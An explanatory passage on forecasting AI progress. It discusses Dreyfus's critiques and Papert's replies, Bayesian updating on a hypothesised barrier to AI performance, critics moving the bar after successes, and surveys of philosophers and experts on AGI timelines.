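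His reason was that a chess program has to judge whether a piece is in danger, which depends on whether another piece defends it, who is ahead and whether either side can force checkmate. Those questions depend in turn on whether other pieces are in danger. If the programmer cuts the definition of danger short, the program will play crudely, but if the definition takes everything into account, the program will loop forever and never move. A human player avoids the problem by making the idea of danger only as precise as the position requires.

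The gap in this argument is that a program with a crude definition can make up for it by looking further ahead. It doesn't need a subtle idea of danger if it can follow the game until the piece has either escaped or gone. Looking ahead takes a lot of computing, but this is a matter of degree. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an attack by the MIT computer scientist Seymour Papert, gives plausible averages of 30 legal moves for a chess position and 7 for a position in checkers, which a program already played well. To look six moves ahead, a program that considers every legal move must examine

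7⁶ = 117,649 sequences in checkers
30⁶ = 729,000,000 sequences in chess

A computer about 6,200 times as fast as another could look as far ahead in chess as the slower one could in checkers. Papert complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the first decade and never asked what a machine a million times as powerful might do.

Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play against a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter printed the game with his remark about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested, correctly, that the remark was a statement of fact, not a prediction. But his claim that significant progress would require a different sort of computer was a prediction, and Deep Blue, a digital computer, showed it was false.

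According to notes of a January 1998 lecture, *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 1998), Dreyfus thought it highly unlikely that a machine would meet Turing's forecast for 2000. He was right again, but this was a safer prediction because only two years remained. Someone who answers "not yet" to every question about AI will be right every year until a machine succeeds. Dreyfus therefore deserves much more credit for his early explanation of why programs were failing than for the number of missed deadlines.

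### Changing the number after a test

Ben should revise his 20% as he gets new evidence. Suppose he chooses a task that the barrier should make very difficult, such as running a small shop for six months while suppliers and customers change. He gives the best AI system a 10% chance of passing if the barrier exists and a 60% chance if it does not.

| | Barrier exists | No barrier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
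| Before the test | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| The system passes | 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.50 |
| The system fails | 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.80 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.50 |

If the system passes, Ben's belief in the barrier should fall to 0.02 ÷ 0.50, or 4%. He would then multiply a performance forecast by 0.96 instead of 0.8, lowering it by 4% instead of 20%. If the system fails, his belief should rise to 0.18 ÷ 0.50, or 36%. Neither result would prove whether the barrier exists.

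A result matters more the further apart the two predictions were. If Ben had thought a pass 60% likely with or without the barrier, he would still be at 20% whatever happened. Anna is in this position with Searle's Chinese room argument, because Searle expects the same behaviour from a machine that understands and from one that doesn't. Neither success nor failure at a task should change her opinion of the argument.

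Papert separated three claims that Dreyfus tended to treat as one: that computers have some limit, that AI research had stalled, and that the limit was near. Only the third would help anyone predict what AI would do next, and it was also the claim that Greenblatt's chess program challenged most. If Dreyfus denied that the program was a significant advance because it was not a world champion, then his limit lay beyond what most people can do. If he accepted it as a significant advance, he had put the limit in the wrong place, and there was little reason to trust his method of finding it. He could still say that there was a limit somewhere, but that would be no reason to change a ten-year forecast.

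### When a critic may move the bar

People who doubt AI often ask for something new after a machine succeeds, and people who believe in it often call this cheating. Ben's table suggests a way to tell whether it is. A critic who says after a pass that they would have expected it all along has raised the probability of a pass on their view from 0.1 to something like 0.6. That may be honest, but the critic must then also stop using earlier failures at the same task as evidence. With 0.6 in both columns, a failure would have left Ben's confidence in the critic's view at 20% instead of raising it to 36%.

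Sometimes the bar should move because the test was bad, as when a model has memorised the answers to a benchmark, and sometimes because the success shows that the task required less than people had thought. When Deep Blue won, many commentators insisted that its brute-force search was quite unlike the way Kasparov explores a position, as Dennett recalled in MIT Technology Review. Anyone who had believed that only a generally intelligent machine could win at chess learned that this was false and was right to look for a different test. People could still disagree about how much the win proved, and Dennett and Dreyfus (2005) debated the question eight years later in *Did Deep Blue's Win over Kasparov Prove That Artificial Intelligence Has Succeeded?*

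It is unfair for a critic to switch from a claim about what AI can do to a claim about whether it has a mind without admitting the switch. Even if the new claim is true, the critic's earlier prediction about performance was still wrong.

In 1965 Dreyfus placed the use of natural language in an area he called totally intractable for digital computers. Language models run on digital computers, and they translate and hold long conversations. A defender can fairly reply that Dreyfus's reasons were about explicit rules, which nobody wrote for these models, and so supported only a narrower conclusion. But the narrower argument doesn't apply to trained networks, so anyone who wants to lower a forecast about current AI must rely on the separate doubts about networks that Dreyfus raised later.

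Enthusiasts also change the standard for success, usually by lowering it. The British scientist W. Ross Ashby praised a geometry program for finding a proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that Pappus of Alexandria had already given the proof in about AD 300. The result did not meet Simon's prediction, which was for a theorem that was both important and new.

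### What philosophers and researchers believe

A reader who can't assess the arguments may want to take a probability from people who have studied them. The PhilPapers Survey of 2020, by the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, asked philosophers whether the Chinese room understands. About 67% answered or leaned towards "doesn't understand" and about 18% "understands". It also asked which groups have some conscious members. About 39% accepted or leaned towards including future AI systems, 27% were against, and most of the rest were neutral.

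These questions are about minds, so a reader who took the 67% as the probability that Searle is right would be in Anna's position and would not change a forecast of AI performance. A newspaper could truthfully report that most philosophers side with Searle, but it would mislead readers if it presented this as expert doubt about what AI will be able to do.

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, reported on a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question was about performance, and it covered only one route to AGI, so a researcher could give that answer and still expect a new idea to produce AGI within ten years. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes, because a method that was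 new in 2025 may be routine by the time somebody quotes the survey.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record on other questions) by 2047.

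The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and their median probability for that is 80%. Their answers therefore imply about a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AGI by 2050, rather than 50%. This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person. The date also depends on the panel agreeing about what counts as AGI, so if its members became stricter, the date would be later even if the machines were just as good.

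Armstrong and colleagues give reasons not to rely much on experts' dates for AGI. Experts tend to judge well when they do similar tasks repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Nobody has had such practice at predicting the arrival of AGI. Two researchers at MIRI collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which included a date. Among dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, so the experts agreed with one another barely more than the non-experts did. More than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made.

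That collection ended in 2012 and consisted of predictions that people had chosen to publish, so we can't conclude from it that a modern panel is equally unreliable. Forecasters now also get frequent feedback from benchmark results, at least on short-range questions. But in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

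Armstrong and colleagues found that experts often do better when they build an explicit model than when they just give a date. For the same reason, a survey would be more useful to Ben if it asked each expert to give separate answers for how likely a barrier is, which tasks it would affect, and when AGI would arrive without one. He could then see which part of the forecast depended on a philosophical argument and replace it with his own figure.
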